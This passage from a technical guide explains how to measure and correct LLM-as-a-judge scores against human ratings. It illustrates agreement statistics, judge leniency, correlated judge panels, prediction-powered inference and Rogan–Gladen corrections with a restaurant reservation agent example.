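The choice of statistic can change how accurate a judge appears. Hadad and colleagues' judge matched the human grade exactly on 58% of 246 hotel answers. Linear kappa was 0.70, and both quadratic kappa and Spearman's correlation were 0.84. Merging the five grades into three (1, 2–3 and 4–5) raised exact agreement to 77% but lowered quadratic kappa to 0.80. The paper's main text reports only the 0.84. It also counts two significant paired tests as evidence of alignment, but these tests check for a difference in level, so significant results suggest that the judge graded systematically higher or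 lower than people did.

### A judge can rank runs correctly and still score them too high

Suppose a waiter and a judge grade four runs, and a run needs a 3 to pass:

| Run | Waiter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Booked a party of 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Booked without asking for a time | 2 | 3 |
| Right table, confusing confirmation | 3 | 4 |
| Right table, one needless question | 4 | 5 |

The judge's order is perfect, but it passes the run in which the agent made up a time. The statistics describe these same eight grades very differently:

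| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.71 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Percent agreement | 0% |

Microsoft's formula gives 75%, just inside the "good" band.

The same thing happened in a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade documents that employees wrote with Microsoft Copilot. Eight trained raters, working in pairs, also graded a sample without seeing the model's scores, and 61 documents received grades from both raters in a pair.

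| | Action plan (maximum 22) | Communications response (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, judge and human average | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Judge's mean score | 13.8 | 17.3 |
| Human mean score | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Weighted kappa, judge and each human rater | −0.41 and −0.26 | −0.24 and −0.14 |
| Weighted kappa, human and human | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The judge put the action plans in much the same order as people did while scoring them 4.2 points higher on average. It is tempting to blame this leniency for the negative kappas, but that doesn't work mathematically. With quadratic weights,

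$$\kappa_w=\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(a,h)}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_h^2+(\mu_a-\mu_h)^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two sets of scores. Leniency makes the denominator larger, which pulls kappa towards 0 but never below it. If both sets of action plan scores had a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.79, kappa would be about 0.6. A constant offset can't make linear kappa negative either. A negative value would normally mean that the judge tended to prefer the documents people liked less, which the rank correlation contradicts. The published kappas may therefore contain an error, and the means and rank correlations are better evidence of what the judge did.

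Whether the leniency matters depends on how the team uses the scores. Farach and colleagues wanted to compare two groups of employees, and they still could because the judge was about equally lenient to both. With a fixed pass mark, many documents that people considered weak would have passed. A team can estimate a consistent offset and subtract it, but that doesn't help once scores reach the top of the scale. On the communications task, the judge gave 68% of documents full marks, so its scores couldn't separate good documents from very good ones.

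Comparing GPT-4o-mini with a second model, GPT-4o, would not have revealed the problem, because the two models agreed closely with each other (ICC 0.92) while GPT-4o-mini agreed much less with people (ICC 0.56). Two models from the same company can easily be lenient in the same way. The human raters also agreed little with each other, which suggests that the rubric was unclear. If so, no judge could have matched them closely.

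### Whose standard the judge matches

In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries on the same four qualities. Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, score them too, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer could truthfully report either number as the judge's agreement with humans.

Each crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why their scores barely correlated with the judge's. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. As the judge grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the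 crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

The summaries came from 16 systems, each summarising the same 100 articles. The experts seem to have responded to differences between the systems, and the crowdworkers to differences between the articles. Which system wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the quality they were rating, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers' ratings were therefore consistent but useless for deciding which system wrote better summaries.

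This doesn't prove that the experts were right. The two groups are also hard to compare because the experts had a second round with scores visible, and the study covers only one dataset and one family of judges. But a restaurant could have the same problem if guests rate a run by whether they got a table, which depends on how busy the evening was, while staff rate it by whether the agent followed the rules. A judge that agrees with the guests could then agree poorly with the staff, and vice versa. The restaurant can test each group by having it rate runs from a good version of the agent and a deliberately worse one. If a group's ratings don't differ between the two, they can't help the restaurant choose between versions, however well the raters agree.

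### How the design of the judge affects its error

Once the team has chosen its human standard, it can compare ways of setting up the judge. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
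- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to one item at a time, and code adds up the answers.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software searches for the instructions that produce the smallest error.

They measured the average distance from expert grades as a share of the scale, so excessive leniency counts as error. These are the results with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

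| Design | Student essays | Harmful replies | Biology answers | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The agent runs are the closest to the restaurant's case. In 70 runs, agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software, and biologists graded each run from 0 to 6. On that scale, an error of 3.8% is about a quarter of a point. Across five judge models and four datasets, the single rubric had or tied for the lowest error in 15 of 20 comparisons. The main exception was the biology answers, where checking one item at a time helped the three smaller models. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, probably because a small model struggles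 with up to 22 items at once.

The two designs that needed tuning, criteria decomposition and prompt optimisation, were tuned on examples that models had written and graded. Dev and colleagues suspect that the judges became fitted to these artificial examples. After prompt optimisation, four models had the same error on the agent runs, 18.8%, which suggests that the instructions had left them little room to judge. The poor results therefore don't rule out that tuning on real labelled runs could work. All five judge models are now old. Only one biologist graded each agent run, so nobody knows how closely two would have agreed.

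### When a judge may replace a human rater

None of these statistics has a fixed threshold for a good enough judge. A correlation of 0.6 may be poor on a task where people agree closely and excellent on one where they rarely do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items that they have all rated.

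It leaves out one person at a time and compares how close that person and the judge each are to the remaining raters. In the earlier party-of-12 example, three people gave 1, 1 and 2 for enforcing the rules. Leaving out the person who gave a 2 leaves two ratings of 1. The judge that gave a 1 is closer to those ratings than this person is, and the judge that gave a 4 is further away.

Let $J_j$ be the share of runs on which the judge is at least as close to the others as person $j$, and $H_j$ the share on which person $j$ is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats person $j$ if

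$$H_j-J_j<\varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for testing several people. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the people.

A judge can therefore pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces. Suppose that, over 100 runs, the judge is at least as close as one expert on 80 and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85. The difference of 0.05 is significantly below the allowance of 0.2, so the judge counts as beating this expert, which it would not do without the allowance.

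Results varied by criterion as well as by task. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with shape. A restaurant should therefore test each criterion separately, since a model might be able to replace staff in rating "communicates clearly" but not "enforces the rules". Showing a model rated examples also helped. On samples of 100 SummEval ratings, GPT-4o-mini beat none of the experts without examples and an average of 77% of them after seeing four rated summaries.

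The requirement that everyone rate the same runs is awkward for a restaurant whose staff work different shifts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove it. Their test needs at least three human ratings per item, but from any raters. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the items and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if it is statistically clear that alpha falls by no more than

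$$0.1\times(1-\alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.6, the largest acceptable fall is 0.04.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, but trying several methods on the same items gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Every text model passed at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive a text was. On one image dataset with known correct answers, nine setups were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate setups did. About 100 items were often sufficient. Rating 100 runs three times each would take the restaurant's staff about 25 hours at five minutes per rating, but no employee would have to read all 100.

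Both tests use people as the standard, so they are easier to pass when the human raters are unreliable. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha among the human raters was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority of raters, even if it disagrees with a smaller group. If guests and staff have different standards, the restaurant should run the test separately for each group.

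## Averaging human and model ratings

When people and model judges have both scored a run, the restaurant can average all the scores, or it can treat the human scores as the standard and use them to correct the judges' scores. If the judges are lenient, averaging leaves some of that leniency in the result, whereas with a correction the restaurant estimates the leniency and subtracts it.

### Ways to average one set of scores

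Suppose three people give a run 2, 2 and 3 on one criterion, and five judges give it 4, 4, 4, 5 and 4.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 7/3 | 2.33 |
| Judge mean | 21/5 | 4.20 |
| Plain mean | 28/8 | 3.50 |
| Trimmed mean | 21/6, without the lowest and highest score | 3.50 |
| Median | midpoint of the fourth and fifth scores | 4 |
| Mean of group means | (2.33 + 4.20)/2 | 3.27 |
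| Reliability-weighted mean | (2 × 7 + 21)/(2 × 3 + 5) | 3.18 |

The reliability-weighted mean gives each rater a weight of $1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that rater's random error, so noisier raters count for less. The table assumes a judge's error has twice the variance of a person's. The weights could also come from a regression on human ratings, which is how AutoMetrics weights its criteria.

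If a run needs a 3 to pass, this one fails on the human mean and passes under every rule that includes the judges.

In a plain mean of ratings from $h$ people and $m$ judges, the people have $h/(h+m)$ of the weight, or 37.5% here, so adding judges reduces their influence. With the same human ratings and a single judge that gave a 4, the mean would be 2.75 and the run would fail. With twenty judges averaging 4.2, it would be 3.96. A team can easily shift the weights this way by accident, because adding a judge costs less than adding a person.

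Medians and trimmed means protect against a few odd scores. For example, when one model judge gave the party-of-12 run a 4 and the other four raters gave it a 1 or a 2, the median was 1. Here, though, the judges outnumber the people, so the median is the judges' score and the people's scores look like outliers. Taking the mean of the group means keeps the people's weight at one half no matter how many judges the team adds, but it also gives the judges one half, which may still be far too much.

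### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces random error, but less so when the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose $k$ raters have errors with equal variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{ks^2+k(k-1)rs^2}{k^2}=\frac{s^2\,(1+(k-1)r)}{k}.$$

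Five independent raters reduce the variance to $0.2s^2$. With a correlation of 0.6, they reduce it only to $0.68s^2$, and no number of raters can reduce it below $0.6s^2$.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores runs one point too high, their mean is also one point too high. In the Gap experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored action plans an average of 4.2 points higher than people did. Averaging a hundred repeated gradings from the model would have left that gap unchanged.

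These two facts determine how much weight the judges should have. Let $V_h$ be the variance of the human mean, $V_j$ the variance of the judge mean, and $b$ the judges' bias. If the people are unbiased and the two groups' errors are independent, an average that gives the judges a weight of $w$ has a mean squared error of

$$(1-w)^2V_h+w^2(V_j+b^2),$$

which is smallest at

$$w=\frac{V_h}{V_h+V_j+b^2}.$$

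The table applies this to three people and five judges. Every rater has an error variance of 0.5, the people's errors are independent, and the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6.

| | Error if judges are unbiased | Error if judges are one point too high |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Plain mean of all eight | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Mean of group means | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Best weight for the judges (33% or 11%) | 0.11 | 0.15 |

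Without bias, every average has less error than the people's scores alone, though the plain mean is only slightly better. With a bias of one point, the plain mean has more than three times the error of the people's scores alone. The mean of group means has less error than the people's scores alone only if the bias is below 0.4 points, and the plain mean only if it is below about 0.16 points.

### Panels of model judges

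In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors correlate, using nine models from seven companies and three datasets of short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label.

On the main dataset, called MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for repeated runs of one task also gives the number of independent judges that the panel was worth:

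$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.2.$$

Nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones, and the first five provided 90% of it. At this correlation, no panel, however large, could provide more information than 2.6 independent judges. Sets of ten human labels provided as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels.

Using judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

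Unanimous verdicts were also weaker evidence than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges had erred independently.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI questions, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a team can identify the best judge only if it already has human labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so a team that picked a judge at random would have gained 4.5 points, on average, by using the panel instead. The judges gave one-word answers to short questions, and their errors may be more or less correlated on long agent runs.

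A panel is least useful when every judge lacks the same information. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses judges that have no reference material and miss the same factual errors. It checks risky acceptances against sources instead of adding more judges. For example, five judges that read only the reservation agent's messages could all accept a false confirmation, but a single check of the booking system would reveal the error.

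### Estimating each rater's reliability

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. For pass/fail ratings it works as follows:

1. It takes the majority vote as a first guess at whether each run is good.
2. It compares each rater's votes with these guesses, which gives the rater's error rates on good runs and on bad ones.
3. It uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each run is good, so that accurate raters count for more.
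4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

If $\pi$ is the share of good runs and $v_i$ is rater $i$'s vote, the third step multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_i\frac{P(v_i\mid\text{good})}{P(v_i\mid\text{bad})}.$$

The model assumes that each run has one true label, that each rater is equally reliable on easy and hard runs, and that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. Multiplying the odds requires the last assumption. In the example with eight scores and a pass mark of 3, two people fail the run, while one person and all five judges pass it. Suppose the model estimates that judges are right 90% of the time and people 70%, and that half of all runs are good. The odds that the run is good are then $9^5\times\frac{3}{7}$, or about 25,000 to 1. If the five judges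 always vote alike, their votes give no more evidence than one vote, and the odds are about 4 to 1.

The reliability estimates can be wrong for the same reason. Judges that share an error agree with each other, so the model estimates that they are accurate and that the people who disagree with them are unreliable. Kohli compared the model with simpler rules. In RewardBench, the fourth dataset, the task is to choose the better of two responses.

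| Questions answered correctly | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

A simple vote did almost as well as weights based on the correct answers. A method that also took the correlations into account did better than the vote on RewardBench but worse on AlphaNLI. Dawid–Skene suits a large group of people who work separately and differ in skill. With three people and five similar model judges, its results are likely to be closer to the judges' ratings than to the people's.

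### Using human ratings to correct the judge

The team can estimate how good the agent is overall without an accurate label for every run. The judge can grade every run while people grade a random sample, which the team then uses to estimate the judge's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the restaurant's 3,000 runs. On 100 randomly chosen runs that people also grade, the judge passes 82% and the people 70%. The judge is therefore 12 points too lenient, and the corrected pass rate is

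$$\hat\theta=\bar J_{\text{all}}-(\bar J_{\text{labelled}}-\bar H_{\text{labelled}})=0.80-(0.82-0.70)=0.68,$$

where $\bar J$ is the judge's average and $\bar H$ the people's. The result is slightly below the people's own 70% because the labelled runs were slightly better than the rest, as the judge's 82% and 80% indicate. Simply averaging the judge's 80% with the people's 70% would give 75%.

How precise the estimate is depends on where the two disagree. Suppose the 100 labelled runs look like this:

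| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 67 | 15 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 15 |

With $m$ labelled runs and $n$ others, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(J-H)}{m}.$$

The first term is tiny because the judge grades so many runs. The second term depends on how much the gap between the judge's ratings and people's ratings varies from run to run. Here the standard error is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 human labels alone.

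PPI trusts the judge fully on the small difference between the labelled runs and the rest. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies that difference by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar H_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda(\bar J_{\text{all}}-\bar J_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge's ratings. For a large log, the best $\lambda$ is close to $\operatorname{Cov}(H,J)/\operatorname{Var}(J)$, which is 0.65 here. With this value, the estimate is 68.7% with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, which is as precise as using about 140 human labels without a judge.

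*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for pass/fail ratings, the best version of PPI++ is equivalent to a more intuitive calculation. People passed 67 of the 82 runs that the judge passed, or 82%, and 3 of the 18 that it failed, or 17%. Applying these rates to the whole log, where the judge passed 80% of runs, gives $0.80\times0.82+0.20\times0.17$, which is again about 69%. On a 1 to 5 scale, a team can replace each judge score with the average human score for the runs that received it. In the paper's simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the judge's scale was uneven, as when the step from 2 to 3 meant much more than the step from 1 to 2.

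If the judge grades a very large number of runs, PPI++ reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ of what the human labels alone would give, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. The formula doesn't include the judge's bias, so the judge that scored every run exactly one point above the waiter would be perfect for a correction, although averaging its scores with the waiter's would put every run half a point too high.

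Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two responses. They corrected two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, using 10% of the votes in each comparison (41 to 49 votes). In some cases, uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true rate, while PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But an ordinary interval from 41 to 49 human votes alone would be at most about 0.26 wide. The correction removed the bias, but these judges agreed with users too rarely to add precision.

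*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives formulas for the number of human and judge ratings needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. All these calculations assume that the labelled runs are a random sample of the log. If the team has deliberately oversampled suspicious runs, it must weight them as in any enriched sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the harder case in which earlier results influence what people label next.

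### Correcting a pass/fail judge by its error rates

An older correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, uses the two error measures from the first section. Let $q_1$ be the share of good runs that the judge passes ("correct passed") and $q_0$ the share of bad runs that it fails ("flawed caught"). If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge will pass a share

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

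of all runs. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the restaurant's labelled runs, $q_1$ is 67/70, or 96%, and $q_0$ is 15/30, or 50%. With $p=0.80$, the corrected pass rate is $0.30/0.457$, or 66%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of this estimate. With $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad runs among the labels, and $n$ other runs, it is approximately

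$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

The denominator causes trouble with weak judges. A judge that guesses at random has $q_0+q_1=1$, so the variance grows without limit as the judge approaches chance. For the restaurant, the standard error is 7.9 points, more than the human labels alone would give:

| Method | Pass rate | Standard error |
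|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 0.7 points, but biased |
| Average of the two pass rates | 75% | 2.4 points, but biased |
| Human labels alone | 70% | 4.6 points |
| PPI | 68% | 4.1 points |
| PPI++ | 69% | 3.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 66% | 7.9 points |

The two biased methods have the smallest standard errors, so a narrow interval around an uncorrected average can be misleading. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect.

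Rogan–Gladen is useful when the agent has changed since people labelled the runs. Suppose a faulty update lowers the true pass rate to 50% and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge then passes 73% of runs. With the old labels, PPI subtracts 12 points and gives 61%, and PPI++ gives 64%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. The judge now overstates the pass rate by 23 points because it passes half of all bad runs, and there are more bad runs than before.

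The method still needs the judge's error rates to stay constant, but they may not. If the update introduces subtler faults, the judge will catch a smaller share of them and $q_0$ will fall. Changing the judge also makes the correction from the old labels unreliable, as Li (2026) notes in *Who Drifted* about corrections that assume a fixed judge.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when this method beats spending the same labels on human grading alone. If the judge is right equally often on good and bad runs, with probability $q$, and can grade unlimited runs for free, the condition is

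$$\theta(1-\theta)\ge\frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

The judge has to be right at least 85% of the time for an agent that succeeds half the time, and about 96% of the time for one that gets 95% of its reservations right. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Even GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

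### Evidence on human-plus-model averages

No one seems to have published an experiment that averages human and model scores of agent runs and checks whether the average is better than the human scores alone. A brief search found no patents on such averages either. Microsoft's Copilot Studio Kit compares a person's grade with the model judge's but doesn't average them. The closest evidence comes from essay exams, where testing companies have combined human and software scoring for years.

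In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two trained people and seven models score 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese, then estimated how consistently different groups of raters would rank the students. A group of one person and two models ranked them more consistently than three models did. But when the essays were replies to an email, that group was less consistent than one person and one model.

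The weights explain this result. The person had half the weight with one model but only a third with two, and the models were much less consistent on this task. On a single email reply, one person's scores had an estimated reliability of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for one model's. If the person's weight had stayed at half, adding a second model of the same kind would have made the average more reliable. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, are now old, and the sample was small. This kind of reliability also doesn't reflect bias that affects all students equally, so it doesn't show whether an average is too lenient for a restaurant's pass mark.

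The GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, has used a scoring program alongside human graders in more than one way. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a check in which one person and the program each grade an essay. If they agree, the person's score stands. If not, a second person grades the essay and the exam uses the average of the two human scores. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) compared six ways of calculating the final score on six samples of essays, and argued in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* that the program's score should count towards it. The exam averages the person's score and the program's when they closely agree, and otherwise brings in a second person, according to *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* by the test preparation company PrepScholar.

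An agreement rule limits the harm from averaging. If the restaurant averages one person's score with a judge's only when the two are within one point, the judge can move the result by at most half a point. In the example with eight scores, the group means are almost two points apart, so under this rule the restaurant would get another human rating and leave the judges out.

A small average bias can hide larger biases for particular groups. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found notable gaps between e-rater's scores and human scores for essays from certain demographic groups. These gaps did not enter the reported scores while e-rater served only as a check, but averaging the human and e-rater scores would have included part of them. A judge could similarly score the reservation agent fairly overall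 but too leniently whenever the party is large.

Another argument for combining ratings is that different scorers notice different things. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that combining several kinds of AI scorer may cover more of what a test should measure when there are no human ratings. For an agent, separate criteria usually provide this coverage better. If waiters are good at judging tone and the judge is good at checking tool calls, the restaurant can have each rate only that criterion, without averaging their ratings.

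### When to average and when to correct

To estimate how often the agent succeeds, the restaurant should have people grade a random sample and use PPI++. Once the judge has graded the log, PPI++ needs no grading beyond that sample, and with enough human labels its estimate is at least as precise as one from the human grades alone. If the true pass rate has changed since people graded the sample, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, provided the judge is accurate and a few new human labels confirm that its error rates haven't changed.

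Correcting the overall rate doesn't determine the score of any particular run. If people have rated that run, their mean is the safest label. Averaging in the model judges' ratings can improve it only after the team has removed most of the judges' bias. Suppose the judges score the labelled runs 1.2 points too high on average. Subtracting this from their mean of 4.2 leaves 3.0, and averaging that with the human mean of 2.33 gives 2.67. The run now fails, as it did with the human ratings alone.

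The restaurant can test whether such an average is worth using by leaving out one person at a time, as Calderon and colleagues do. It predicts that person's score first from the other people's mean and then from an average that includes the judges, using different runs to estimate the judges' bias. If including the judges doesn't bring the predictions closer to the person's actual scores, the restaurant should leave the judges out of the label.

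All of this treats human ratings as the standard, which makes sense for house rules and hospitality but less so for facts that people often get wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater checked factual claims with 87.7% accuracy, while a majority vote of people reached 80.6%. Adjusting the AI's ratings to match the people's would have made them less accurate. The researchers instead kept the AI's rating when its confidence was high and used the people's majority vote when its confidence was low. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, because people were more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence cases.

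## Using the spread of ratings to find disputed runs and unclear criteria

Suppose four people rate two of the restaurant's runs for clear communication. They give one run 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the other 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both runs have a mean of 3, but two people thought the second run was excellent and two thought it was terrible. The restaurant should find out why they disagreed before it uses that mean.

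### Four measures of spread

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation uses every score. For $n$ scores $x_i$ with mean $\bar x$, it is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

The interquartile range is the upper quartile minus the lower quartile, which are the medians of the upper and lower halves of the sorted scores. Majority agreement, which He, Shan and colleagues (2026) use in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, is the share of raters whose score matches the panel's median or most common score. The table uses the median.

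| Scores | Mean | Range | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0% |
| 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 4 | 1.41 | 2 | 50% |
| 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 (party of 12) | 1.8 | 3 | 1.17 | 2 | 60% |

The range works with as few as two raters, and anyone can check it by eye. But it tends to grow with the number of raters. If scores follow a bell curve, the average range is about 1.7 standard deviations with three raters, 2.5 with six and 3.0 with nine. A run with extra raters will therefore look more disputed than it is, so the team should compare ranges only between runs with the same number of ratings.

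The standard deviation treats every step on the scale as equally large, but scores on an ordinal scale have only an order, and the steps between them may differ in size. It suits repeated scores from one judge on a fine scale better than three people's marks out of 5.

The interquartile range needs a larger panel, because some software calculates quartiles differently and would give 1 instead of 2 for both of the last two rows. It is more stable with nine raters, but it stays at 0 when eight agree and one dissents. That helps when the dissenter clicked the wrong button, but it also hides the disagreement when the dissenter was the only one who read the tool calls.

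Majority agreement requires no assumption about the size of the steps between scores, but it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 count as less disputed than 3, 4 and 5 because two raters match. With an even number of raters, the median can also fall between two scores, so that no rater matches it. For three to five raters on a 1 to 5 scale, the range is usually the best choice, provided the team also looks at the scores themselves.

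### Spread within groups and between them

If three people give a run a 2 and three judges give it a 4, neither group has any spread, and all the disagreement lies between them. A single measure over all six scores hides this. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits exactly into the two parts:

$$s^2=\underbrace{\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}s_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}(\bar x_g-\bar x)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

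Here group $g$ supplies $n_g$ of the $N$ scores and has mean $\bar x_g$ and variance $s_g^2$.

| People | Judges | Total variance | Within people | Within judges | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The last row is the run with eight scores from the discussion of averages. More than four fifths of the variance in its scores comes from the difference between people and model judges, so adding more raters of either kind would do little to settle the disagreement.

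The team should check whether the same gap appears on other runs. If the judges score two points higher on almost every run, they are lenient, and the team can correct for that. If the gap appears only with large parties, the judges are probably missing something about those runs. As with the party of 12, close agreement among people suggests that the gap comes from the judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine human raters had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so differences among them could hardly explain a large disagreement with a judge.

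In the second row of the table, the people disagree and the judges all give the middle score, 3. Their agreement doesn't resolve the dispute, since 3 may not be a score that any of the three people would accept as fair after discussing it.

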